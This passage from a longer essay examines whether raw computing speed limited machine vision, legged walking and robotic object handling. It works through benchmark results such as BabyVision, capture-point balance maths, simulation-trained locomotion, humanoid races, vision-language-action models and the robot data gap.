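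A single completed picture is therefore weak evidence that a program has found out what is there. A generator can add a collar to the cat's hidden neck, but a person would say that they can't tell whether it has one. A hundred completions are more informative. If 30 of them have a collar, we could treat 30% as an estimate of the probability that the cat has one, provided that the training photographs were a fair sample of such cats. People's filling in has a similar limit, since the volunteers who saw text spread across a grey square couldn't read the filled-in text.

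### Video models and picture generators on visual puzzles

Video is harder because objects that go out of view have to reappear correctly. If a red ball rolls behind a box, it should come out on the other side, still red and at about the right moment, even though no frame shows it while it is hidden. A program that only made each frame look realistic could let the ball vanish or come out blue. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, cite evidence that infants understand by three or four months that hidden objects continue to exist.

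*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes tests of Google's video generator Veo 3 on visual tasks it was not specifically trained for, which is what "zero-shot" means. The researchers gave it only instructions, and it produced eight-second videos of 192 frames. They compared it with Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier, to show how quickly such models were improving.

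Their main argument is that one capable model's success is enough to show that video models can reason about what they see. That is fair as a claim about what is possible, but a model could meet this standard and still fail most of the time. The video generator also may not have done all the reasoning. A language model rewrites the instructions before the generator receives them, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks.

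Chen and colleagues tested reliability more directly, using still-image generators. They gave three models 280 visual puzzles and asked them to mark the answers on the pictures, for example by drawing the way through a maze, where a path can look convincing but go through a wall. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest at 18.3%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 at 9.8% and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit at 4.8%. In three runs, none of the models solved any of the 18 mazes or 12 puzzles about connecting lines.

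### Tests of basic vision

The main BabyVision test measures how well models that take in pictures and answer in words do tasks that young children find easy. It has 388 questions of 22 types, such as finding two identical shapes, following a line through a tangle, and working out how an object looks from the side. Chen and colleagues chose pictures with little text and nothing that required cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%.

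The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group. The children had one 45-minute lesson to finish. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, so the exact gaps may not hold elsewhere.

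Counting blocks in a pile is the task in the test most like seeing the cat behind the fence. Some blocks are hidden, but people can work out that they are there because something has to hold up the ones above. The adults got every question of this type right, while the best model got 20.5% right.

Larger models did only somewhat better. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, going from 4 billion to 235 billion weights raised the overall score from 14.6% to 22.2%, and the 8-billion-weight model did slightly worse than the 4-billion-weight one. Chen and colleagues think the models lose information when they turn shapes into something like words. The exact curve of a line is hard to describe, and a model that follows a tangled line by describing it can easily switch to another line where the two cross. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it comes from reading the models' wrong answers.

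Scores were much higher by July. Kimi (2026), the website for the Chinese company Moonshot AI's models, published results for models that could also use Python. This presumably lets a model write small programs to enlarge part of a picture or measure it.

| Who took the test | Published | Python | BabyVision score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | January 2026 | No | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | No | 49.7% |
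| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | No | 34.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Yes | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Yes | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | 85.7% |

Moonshot staff helped create BabyVision, but the company reports that two competing models scored higher than its own. The best score is less than four points below the adults'.

Part of the improvement probably came from Python and part from better models, but these figures don't show how much came from each. The same release includes results on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, that give some idea of how much the tools help. Claude Fable 5 solved 23% without Python and 46% with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% without it and 35% with it, counting a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts was right. On Moonshot's own test of basic perception, no model scored above 60%, though the company gives no human score for comparison.

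Small programs can help a lot, which bears on the argument about speed. Following a line from point to point takes very few operations, and a PDP-10 could have done it. The models of January 2026 ran on chips about a billion times as fast and still lost track of lines. They could probably have written such a program if asked, but the test gave them no way to run it on the picture.

Completing a hidden object is different, because no simple measurement will reveal it. The early machines lacked a prior, meaning knowledge of what the hidden part is likely to look like. Networks have since learned a fairly good one from photographs without needing a body, although a child can walk round the fence and check. This learning took a lot of computing power. Training AlexNet was already far beyond a PDP-10, and training a large masked autoencoder takes far more operations still. A faster computer would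 therefore have helped researchers in the 1970s to acquire the missing knowledge, but only if they had thought of learning it from pictures and had enough of them.

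## Walking and running

A walking robot has to react in time to stay upright, whereas a program completing a photograph can run all night. So if a lack of raw speed held back any of these skills, it was most likely walking. But keeping an idealised robot upright takes very little calculation, and some machines can walk downhill without a computer. Most of the difficulty comes from things the idealised version leaves out, such as real ground and real motors.

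### Balance as an upside-down pendulum

Engineers often treat a walking robot as a single weight on top of a weightless leg, like a broom balanced on a palm. Reher and Ames (2020), in *Dynamic Walking*, a review of research on two-legged robots, describe the standard version, the linear inverted pendulum. It assumes that the body stays at a constant height, which gives

acceleration = (g/z)(x − p)

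Here x is the horizontal position of the body, p is the position of the foot, z is the height of the body, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A body directly above its foot doesn't accelerate. If it gets ahead of the foot, it accelerates forwards, and the further ahead it gets, the faster it accelerates.

Whether the robot is about to fall also depends on its velocity v. Position and velocity can be combined into one quantity, the capture point:

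c = x + v√(z/g)

The capture point is where the robot has to put its foot to come to rest. The equation for acceleration implies that the gap between the capture point and the foot, c − p, grows at a rate of (c − p)/√(z/g). For a body 0.9 metres high, √(z/g) is about 0.3 seconds, so the gap grows about 2.7-fold every 0.3 seconds. An error of 1 cm becomes 2.7 cm, then 7.4 cm, then 20 cm after 0.9 seconds.

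If the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres ahead of the body. A foot placed there will stop the robot. To keep walking, the robot puts its foot down slightly short of that point, so that the body passes over it. *The Simplest Balance Controller for Dynamic Walking* (2022) describes a method that does little more than this. It makes the position of the next step a linear function of the body's velocity and puts the foot down after a fixed time.

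Calculating the capture point and comparing it with the foot's position takes fewer than ten operations. Doing this fifty times a second takes under 500 operations per second, far fewer than a PDP-10 could perform. The brain's slow neurons also have enough time, since 0.3 seconds is long enough for 60 of the five-millisecond steps in Feldman and Ballard's argument.

### Slipping, contact and delay

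The pendulum model ignores the possibility that the foot will slip. A real foot can push on the ground but not pull, and it slips if the sideways push exceeds the downward push multiplied by the coefficient of friction. In the model, the sideways push divided by the downward push equals (x − p)/z. Stopping from 0.5 metres per second in one step therefore takes a coefficient of at least 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the foot would slide, and the robot would need several shorter steps to stop.

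Contact with the ground causes another problem, because the equations that describe the robot's motion change each time a foot lands or lifts off. A controller that chooses a foothold therefore has to predict what will happen after the next landing. *Imprecise dynamic walking with time-projection control* (2018) gives this as the reason foot placement is hard. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adds that the points of contact depend on the movement, so engineers can't list them in advance. Formulas for the robot's behaviour are also often inaccurate, and its sensors and software add noise and delay.

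Speed matters here because it shortens the delay before the robot reacts. Suppose a push moves the capture point 8 cm ahead of the ankle, and the foot extends 10 cm ahead of it. The robot can recover without a step by pressing down with its toes, which moves p forwards. If it reacts after 20 milliseconds, the capture point is 8.5 cm ahead of the ankle, still within the length of the foot. If it takes 100 milliseconds, the capture point is 11 cm ahead, beyond the toes, and the robot has to step.

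A short delay can make a robot much worse at controlling its speed, but how much worse depends on what the robot has learned. In simulations for *LoComposition* (2026), researchers added a 20-millisecond delay to the control of a four-legged robot. The typical error in its speed rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second with one policy, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 with another that had also learned to save energy.

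Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, found something similar with a humanoid that uses a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. As well as training its network to walk, they trained it to predict the camera's view from body-sensor readings, and the reverse, and to predict its own next internal state after each movement. When the camera pictures arrived 20 milliseconds late, the humanoid crossed 96.8% of gaps in simulation, compared with 19.4% for a version without the extra training.

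A faster processor would remove only part of such delays, because cameras, communication between components and motors all take time too.

The slow-run test needs a simulated robot here, because a real one would keep falling while its computer calculated the next command. A simulator can pause for as long as each calculation takes. If the simulated robot still falls over, its controller lacks something besides computing speed.

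### A walker with no computer

Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines with no motors, sensors or computer. If someone starts such a machine carefully on a gentle slope, it settles into a steady walk much like a person's. Its legs swing like pendulums, and gravity replaces the energy it loses each time a foot hits the ground.

The steady walk can also correct small disturbances. Suppose every footfall takes away 30% of the machine's energy of motion, and every step downhill adds 3 joules. A machine with 7 joules keeps its pace, because 0.7 × (7 + 3) = 7. If a push raises its energy to 10 joules, the energy falls to 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 after the next step, then to 8.5, then to 8.0, and gradually returns to 7. The machine is falling at every moment, but the errors shrink over several steps without any calculation.

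A later passive walker with knees and swinging arms was 85 cm tall and weighed 4.8 kg. It walked down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre per second, using only the 1.3 watts it got from losing height.

Engineers can add motors to passive walking machines. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* describes a robot with a few motors and simple controllers that could walk on flat ground and up a slight slope. The idea was that the body's own motion would solve much of the control problem, leaving less for the motors to do.

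The passive machine's body replaced computation entirely, which engineering could not do for recognising a cat. But the machine worked only on smooth, gentle slopes. Reher and Ames note that a passive machine has little or no way of responding to a disturbance. In Moravec's comparison with aeroplanes, it would be a glider, well suited to calm air.

### Gaits designed by hand

The earliest walking robots had no deadline for calculating their next movement. They always kept their centre of mass above the area their feet covered, so they could freeze at any moment without falling. Reher and Ames trace this method to WABOT-1, which researchers at Waseda University in Japan built in the early 1970s. Some two-legged walking was therefore possible in the days of the PDP-10, though only with very cautious movements.

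In the 1980s Marc Raibert, who later founded the robot company Boston Dynamics, took the opposite approach and built robots that hopped on a springy leg and had to keep moving to stay upright. One reached 1 metre per second while a boom kept it from falling sideways. Another balanced in all directions without support. Their controllers used a few simple rules, such as placing the foot according to the robot's speed.

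Honda's humanoid ASIMO had flat feet and motors strong enough to control its ankles. A robot like this can move p anywhere between heel and toe without taking a step. Engineers plan a path for the body, use the pendulum equation to work out where p must be at each moment, and keep p under the foot. Reher and Ames describe this as perhaps the most popular method of walking control, but also a conservative one. It rules out many movements that people make easily, such as toppling forwards on purpose to start a run.

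In the early 2000s Jessy Grizzle and others developed a method for robots that can't control their ankles in this way. The controller sets each joint's angle according to how far the body has travelled over the foot, rather than by a clock, so if something slows the body down, the legs slow down too. The method came with mathematical guarantees of a stable gait, and it later produced fast running and efficient humanoid walking. The advance came from better mathematics, though Reher and Ames also credit the computing power needed to find good gaits.

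The final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots organised by a US military research agency, showed the limits of hand-designed walking in June 2015. Many teams used pendulum models, which were mature and reliable by then, but several robots fell, some while opening a door, getting out of a car or crossing rubble. These tasks involve contacts that a model of a pendulum on a flat floor leaves out. The robots had computers thousands of times faster than a PDP-10, and the pendulum equation takes only a few operations, so computing it was not the obstacle.

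Hwangbo and colleagues explain why this kind of engineering progressed slowly. A typical controller has separate parts that choose a foothold, plan the foot's path to it and move the joints along that path. Each part relies on approximations that hold only for a limited range of movements, so engineers restrict the robot to that range. They can spend months adjusting the parts by hand for each new robot, or even each new movement.

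Other researchers had the robot calculate the best movement as it went along. Computing speed did limit this approach, because the calculation was so demanding that they often had to reduce its precision or run it on a powerful computer outside the robot. Even then, it performed worse than the best hand-tuned controllers.

### Practising in simulation

With reinforcement learning, most of this calculation happens before the robot takes its first real step. The learning could in principle happen on a real robot, but Hwangbo and colleagues note that a complex skill typically takes weeks or months of movement to learn. The robot may also thrash unpredictably while it learns, which endangers the robot and anyone nearby.

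The researchers therefore used a simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Ordinary physics described its rigid legs well, but its springy motors were too complicated to describe with formulas, so they recorded the real motors responding to commands and trained a neural network to predict the resulting forces. The simulation ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a personal computer, and no training session took more than eleven hours.

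With the resulting policies, ANYmal ran 25% faster than its previous record. It could also get up after a fall, which no robot of comparable complexity had done before. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a further policy entirely in simulation. With this policy, ANYmal crossed natural terrain that robots in earlier published work could not, using only sensors in its body.

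Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) reduced the training time for walking to under twenty minutes in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The policy receives an observation fifty times per simulated second. The observation includes the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of every joint, the policy's previous action, and the height of the ground at 108 nearby points. The policy responds with an action, which is a target position for each joint. A simple controller then turns the motors towards those positions.

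The program scores the result with a reward that has nine parts. The largest rewards the robot for moving at the commanded velocity:

reward = exp(−error²/0.25)

A perfect match earns 1, an error of 0.5 metres per second earns 0.37, and an error of 1 metre per second earns about 0.02. Other parts of the reward penalise collisions, jerky movements and large motor forces, and one encourages longer steps. It doesn't specify the order in which to move the legs.

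At first the robots flail and fall. The policy's actions are partly random, and the training program reinforces the attempts that earn more reward than predicted.

Rudin and colleagues did this with 4,096 simulated robots at once on one graphics chip. Each robot took 24 steps, or about half a second of simulated time, before every adjustment, and there were 1,500 adjustments:

4,096 × 24 × 1,500 × 0.02 seconds ≈ 2.9 million seconds

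This is about 34 days of practice. The robots started on easy ground, and those that crossed it moved on to harder ground, with stairs rising from 5 to 20 cm. Those that covered less than half the required distance moved back to easier ground.

No simulation matches reality exactly, so the researchers varied the friction of the ground, added errors to the sensor readings, and pushed each simulated robot every ten seconds, changing its velocity by up to 1 metre per second. A policy that copes with these variations is more likely to cope with a real floor, whose exact friction is unknown.

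The trained policy climbed 20 cm stairs in simulation almost every time. The real ANYmal also went up and down stairs with it, but less reliably. Errors in the robot's map of the ground caused trouble at high speeds, so the researchers limited the robot to 0.6 metres per second.

Training time fell almost in proportion to the number of simulated robots up to about 4,000, after which the gains slowed. When the total practice before each adjustment was fixed, using very large numbers of robots made the policy worse, because each robot's turn became too short to show the consequences of its actions. For example, a bad step may not cause a fall until half a second later.

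People still supplied a lot of knowledge. The first policies often walked with a dragging leg or an oddly high body until the researchers adjusted the reward. When they switched to Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk.

### Humanoids on stairs and stepping stones

Walking on two legs leaves much less room for error than walking on four. Four-legged robots can sometimes climb stairs without seeing them, but humanoids have to place their feet precisely, according to *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026). The robot in the paper, a Unitree G1, had feet 21 cm long and had to cross stepping stones 25 cm wide with 60 cm gaps.

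The researchers first trained separate policies for slopes, climbing stairs, descending stairs and stepping stones, giving each policy an exact map of the simulated ground. A single network then learned to imitate all of them using images from depth cameras, which a real robot has. In simulation, it completed a mixed course 10 times out of 10 in each direction. On a similar real course, it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. Three runs failed because a foot landed too near an edge, two at the stepping stones and one on the stairs. Another failed because the robot's 2 kg load swung.

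Other systems have done better on single obstacles. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), Lyu and colleagues' humanoid failed only twice in 100 real trials, both times at a 70 cm gap. It also went up and down stairs backwards in all 20 attempts, although its camera couldn't see the steps behind it and it sometimes hit the first step before adjusting. The paper reports tests on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and narrow beams, but none on rough outdoor ground.

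*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) penalised foot placements near edges during training. Its robot then climbed a staircase in all ten trials, compared with eight of ten without the penalty. But it used different policies for stairs, platforms and running, and had to stop to switch between them. The robot in *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) could run towards a staircase at 2 metres per second and slow down by itself before climbing. It climbed six real staircases of different shapes.

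| Source | Test on a real humanoid | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lyu and colleagues | One obstacle at a time, including stairs, a gap and stepping stones | 98 of 100 |
| *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* | One obstacle at a time, including stairs, gaps and beams | 37 of 40 |
| *Hiking in the Wild* | Climbing stairs | 10 of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A whole mixed course, about 200 metres of walking | 6 of 10 |

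These robots clearly can walk on difficult ground, but their reliability is harder to judge. Small failure rates add up, as they did in the imaginary 50-step task, so a robot that succeeds at 98% of obstacles would pass 50 in a row only about 36% of the time. A robot that completes 200 metres of Zhang and colleagues' course 60% of the time would get through a kilometre of it only about 8% of the time. Ten runs are too few to measure the rate precisely, and most pavements are easier than stepping stones, but healthy people fall much less often than this.

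Vision is still a weak point. When Lyu and colleagues froze the camera image in simulation, their robot climbed every staircase but failed at every gap and set of stepping stones. It presumably managed the stairs because one step is much like the next and the robot can sense them through its legs. A person can step on a stone after glancing at it and looking away. Lyu and colleagues propose giving the robot a memory of the ground it has already seen.

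### The Beijing races

Robots have improved quickly at running. Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025. The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only 6 of the 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). A year later Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, steered itself and won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds under remote control, but the scoring rules favoured robots that steered themselves.

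Lightning's average speed was about 7 metres per second, compared with 2.2 for the previous year's winner. But on the last stretch it ran into a barricade and fell, and people had to help it up. Another robot fell at the starting line. The Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that, according to organisers, about 40% of the robots steered themselves.

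On the opening day of the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran the distance in 8.86 seconds on the eve of the final and won the final in 8.64. The size of the improvement over 2025 is unclear because Global Times reported two different best times for that year, 21.50 seconds in *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) and "over 12 seconds" in *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026).

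The robots also had trouble stopping, and several of the finalists, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes staff spraying sparking robots with fire extinguishers and carrying almost all of the runners away on stretchers. The pendulum model gives a rough estimate of why stopping is hard. At Tiangong Ultra's average speed of 11.6 metres per second, the capture point of a body 0.9 metres high is about 3.5 metres ahead, far beyond the reach of any leg. A sprinter therefore needs many steps to stop and has to stay balanced throughout.

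A running track is flat, dry and known in advance, so a race leaves out most of what makes walking hard for robots. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), the roboticist Dennis Hong called the sprint a significant milestone because higher speeds make balancing more difficult and increase the impacts and strain on the machinery. But he thought the harder questions were whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on working.

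Obstacle races test somewhat more. The policy in *DAMP* (2026) took a humanoid through the whole 100-metre obstacle course of the 2025 games, but teams knew the types of obstacle beforehand from the official rules.

The races are better evidence about robots' bodies than about their intelligence. Lightning has legs about 95 cm long and a liquid-cooling system, which Honor largely developed itself. A robot can't run for 50 minutes if its motors overheat, however good its control policy is. Another roboticist, Alan Fern, attributed the half-marathon result to Chinese manufacturing of robot hardware more than to any major scientific advance.

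### Practice, simulation and better bodies

Hwangbo and colleagues' figures show that a good policy needs little raw speed once it exists. Their network took 25 microseconds to produce a command, using about 0.1% of the robot's available computing power. At ten billion operations per second, a generous estimate of the processor's speed, that is at most 250,000 operations per command. A PDP-10 would have needed up to a quarter of a second, which is too slow for a robot that needs a command every 20 milliseconds. But the 20-MIPS desktop computer that Moravec had in 1992 could have produced each command in about 12 milliseconds. Computers were therefore fast enough to run such a policy for at least a quarter of a century before anyone developed one in 2019.

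Training takes far more computation. The graphics chip that Rudin and colleagues used can perform roughly 4 × 10^13 operations per second, so it performed at most about 5 × 10^16 in twenty minutes, a tenth of what AlexNet's training required. Moravec's desktop would have needed about 76 years to do the same number. Even if the chip used only 1% of its capacity for useful work, the desktop would have needed about nine months for one training run, and Rudin and colleagues made many runs to find rewards and settings that worked.

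Walking robots mainly lacked practice on ground that pushed back, slipped and varied, and bodies strong enough to use what they had learned. Simulation supplied the practice once researchers had worked out how to imitate real motors and randomise what they couldn't measure. Step 3 is therefore right that a faster processor inside the robot would not have been enough. But the practice depended on faster computers, because 34 days of falling over is feasible only when it can be simulated in twenty minutes without damaging a robot.

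## Handling objects

A walking robot touches the world mainly with its feet, and researchers can simulate feet on the ground well enough to train a walking policy in twenty minutes. Hands have to deal with objects as varied as wine glasses, wet towels, eggs and shirt buttons. By 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm that could pick up and stack blocks. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg said in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. Handling objects is therefore the hardest test of the reply that learned systems can now do the things people do without effort.

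### Why hands are harder than legs

Suppose a hand holds a 300-gram glass between two fingertips. Friction at the two contacts has to support the glass's weight, about 2.9 newtons, so each finger must press with a force of at least

force = weight / (2 × coefficient of friction)

If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger must press with 2.9 newtons to hold the glass. If the glass is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, each must press with 7.4 newtons, enough to dent a thin plastic cup. A camera can't measure friction directly, so the robot has to estimate the friction and then adjust its grip by touch.

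Friction also makes hands hard to simulate. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, explains that the points where a gripper touches an object keep changing, their materials bend slightly, and the friction depends on microscopic bumps. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Researchers varied the friction in simulation until the walking policy could cope with many kinds of floor. This probably helps less with hands, because a grip firm enough for the slipperiest object may crush the softest.

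Hands can also move in more ways. Goldberg told the podcast 80,000 Hours that six numbers describe an object's position and orientation, while a hand with fingers takes about twenty. If each of twenty joints had only ten positions, the hand could form 10^20 poses, whereas a writer choosing the next word has about 20,000 options. Goldberg concludes that robots need vastly more examples than language models. But the number of possibilities is a poor guide to the number of examples needed. Networks can learn to complete photographs because real photographs are a tiny, orderly fraction of all possible images, and useful grips may likewise be a tiny, orderly fraction of all possible hand poses.

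Handling objects is easier than walking in one respect, because an object such as a towel on a table stays put while the robot calculates. The slow-run test therefore works on a real robot here.

### Vision-language-action models

Many of the robots that handle objects now use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns pictures and an instruction into movement. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a 2026 example, π0.7, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Such a model works roughly as follows:

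1. The robot's cameras take pictures, and a person gives an instruction such as "fold the T-shirt".
2. The program cuts the pictures into patches and the instruction into pieces of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers.
3. A large network that has already trained on pictures and text processes all of these together. In π0.7 this is Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion weights.
4. A smaller network, with 860 million weights in π0.7, uses the result to produce a short run of motor commands.
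5. The robot carries out the commands, takes new pictures and starts again.

A run might contain ten commands, as in an open model that *RoboHarness* (2026) tested. At 15 commands per second, the robot would finish a run and look again every two-thirds of a second.

The large network already contains some information about what a T-shirt looks like. It learns the movements from demonstrations, in which a person usually operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the pictures and the motor commands. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's commands closer to the person's.

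A model trained to minimise the squared difference between its movements and the demonstrators' tends to average them, the same problem that made completed photographs blurry. If half the demonstrators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement goes straight into the cup. Many models therefore start from random commands and remove the noise step by step, as picture generators do, so that they settle on one route.

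Physical Intelligence also labels each demonstration with its quality and speed, so π0.7 can learn from slow or failed attempts without treating them as good examples.

### Trials in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 the American company Figure reported testing a humanoid robot, running a model called Helix 2.5, on three household chores in 30 homes around San Francisco. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules. The robot had practised the chores elsewhere, but the homes, towels, toys and bedding were new to it. Figure gave no credit for a partly finished chore and counted a run as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

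The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. It made a bed in 67% of attempts, folded towels in 62% and tidied a living room in 40%, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* (2026).

Tidying meant putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each. If the attempts were independent, a 40% success rate over 14 toys implies about 94% per toy, since 0.937^14 ≈ 0.40. So the robot was fairly good at picking up a toy it had never seen, but small failure rates add up over a whole room. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself says general humanoid robotics is not solved. A competitor, 1X, plans to let buyers of its home robot book a remote human operator for unfamiliar chores.

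Robots are far more reliable at jobs they have practised. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist reported that its model GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time at several simple jobs, after about an hour of robot data for each. Its previous model, GEN-0, averaged 64%. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed blocks more than 1,800 times without help. It also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. These jobs were repetitive, though, and Generalist says some other tasks did not reach 99%.

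Other systems have done well when only part of the situation was new. π0.7 folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a two-armed industrial robot for which Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first try with that robot. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), the model VLAct scored 82.5% on longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, compared with 47.5% for a similar model without the paper's extra pretraining. Both scores include credit for finished steps, and each task had only ten attempts.

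It is often hard to know how new a task is to a robot. Physical Intelligence had its model π0.7 put a sweet potato in an air fryer, which it could do only when a person talked it through the steps. The company found only two training examples of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public collection called DROID. But The Decoder reported that the DROID video shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task.

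Since September 2026, the fastest progress has come from general language models that control robots by writing code. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models across many robot tests, including five tracked since January 2025. In August 2025, the best model could reliably do 17% of the tasks in these five tests, meaning that it succeeded at least 80% of the time. The best model's share rose to a quarter by August 2026 and 43% by November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now rank above every model built specifically for robots.

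On the hardest tasks in a test with real robots, the best language model fully finishes only one in ten. Playground estimates that each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Most of that time and money appears to go to failed attempts, because Playground estimates that the same robot would need about 3 minutes per finished task if it succeeded nine times in ten. A faster robot would spend less time on each failure, but it wouldn't succeed more often.

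### Goldberg's data gap

Goldberg thinks the main shortage is data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that train a large model. For text alone, someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would get through about 131 million words a year, so 100,000 years is equivalent to about 13 trillion words. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and in August 2025 the largest reported collection of this kind held roughly one year's worth:

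100,000 years / 1 year = 100,000

Remote control closes the gap slowly, because a person operating a robot for eight hours produces only eight hours of data. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't reliably work out exact finger movements from two-dimensional video. Goldberg therefore recommends using conventional engineering to build robots that do one job well enough to sell, and then collecting data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from robots that sort packages.

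He adds that at the current rate of data collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. That rate has already changed a great deal. The table gives the length of some later collections in years, at 8,760 hours per year.

| Collection | What it records | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data for a large vision-language model | Text and images | 100,000 years |
| Largest robot collection in August 2025 | Robots under remote control | About 1 year |
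| GEN-0, November 2025 | People's hand movements | 31 years |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | People's hand movements | 57 years |
| Figure's Index, September 2026 | Video of people's everyday actions | Growing by about 2,100 years per year |

The last number comes from Figure's statement that Index gains 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Index would reach 100,000 years of video in less than half a century. However, the three newest collections record people instead of robots, so they close Goldberg's gap only if robots can learn from human movements.

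Years are also a crude unit, because nobody knows whether a language model learns as much from a year of reading as a robot does from a year of movement. The seven-year-old in Zhang and Deng's comparison must either get much richer data each hour than a robot does or learn better from it.

### Brooks on touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks touch is a large part of what makes human experience richer. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises companies that try to teach robots from video of people's hands. The company Figure had just announced such a plan in *Project Go-Big*. Its robot had learned from human video where to walk, which requires no skill with the hands.

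Brooks's argument starts from the earlier successes of learned systems. Networks learned to recognise speech after engineers had split the sound into frequency bands, a technique from the telephone industry. They learned to label photographs with the help of the convolutional design, and they learned to write from text that a program had already divided into pieces of words. In each case, people had long known how to record the signal and which parts of it mattered. There is no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

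Brooks also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, can't pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. The hand's hairless skin has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object beginning to slip, so a person can grip harder before it falls.

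The second film shows that touch matters, but the woman lit the match with numb fingertips in about 28 seconds, so she passed the slow-run test. However, she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she had learned the skill with normal fingers. A robot learning from video would have none of these advantages.

Helix 2.5 is weaker evidence against Brooks than it seems, because although it learned mainly from video of people, its tasks are poor tests of dexterity. The essay quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had already explained that folding towels takes little force, that a hand that can only open and close is enough, and that an error of 1 to 3 cm does no harm. Figure's rule was that a towel's corners had to meet within an inch (2.5 cm). Making beds and picking up toys don't need much finer control either.

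GEN-1 is better evidence against Brooks, since it had a 99% success rate at fitting phones into cases. Its training data came from people wearing recording devices, and Generalist says that people operating robots remotely are slower and clumsier, partly because they can't feel the forces on the object. So the people in GEN-1's data probably used touch, even if the model could learn their movements without touch.

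Figure has added touch sensors to its robot's fingertips and cameras to its palms, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says both feed into the policy. The home trials used the same model of robot. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with makers of humanoids for investors.

### Measured returns to robot data

Developers answer both critics with scaling laws. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, fits this curve:

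L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

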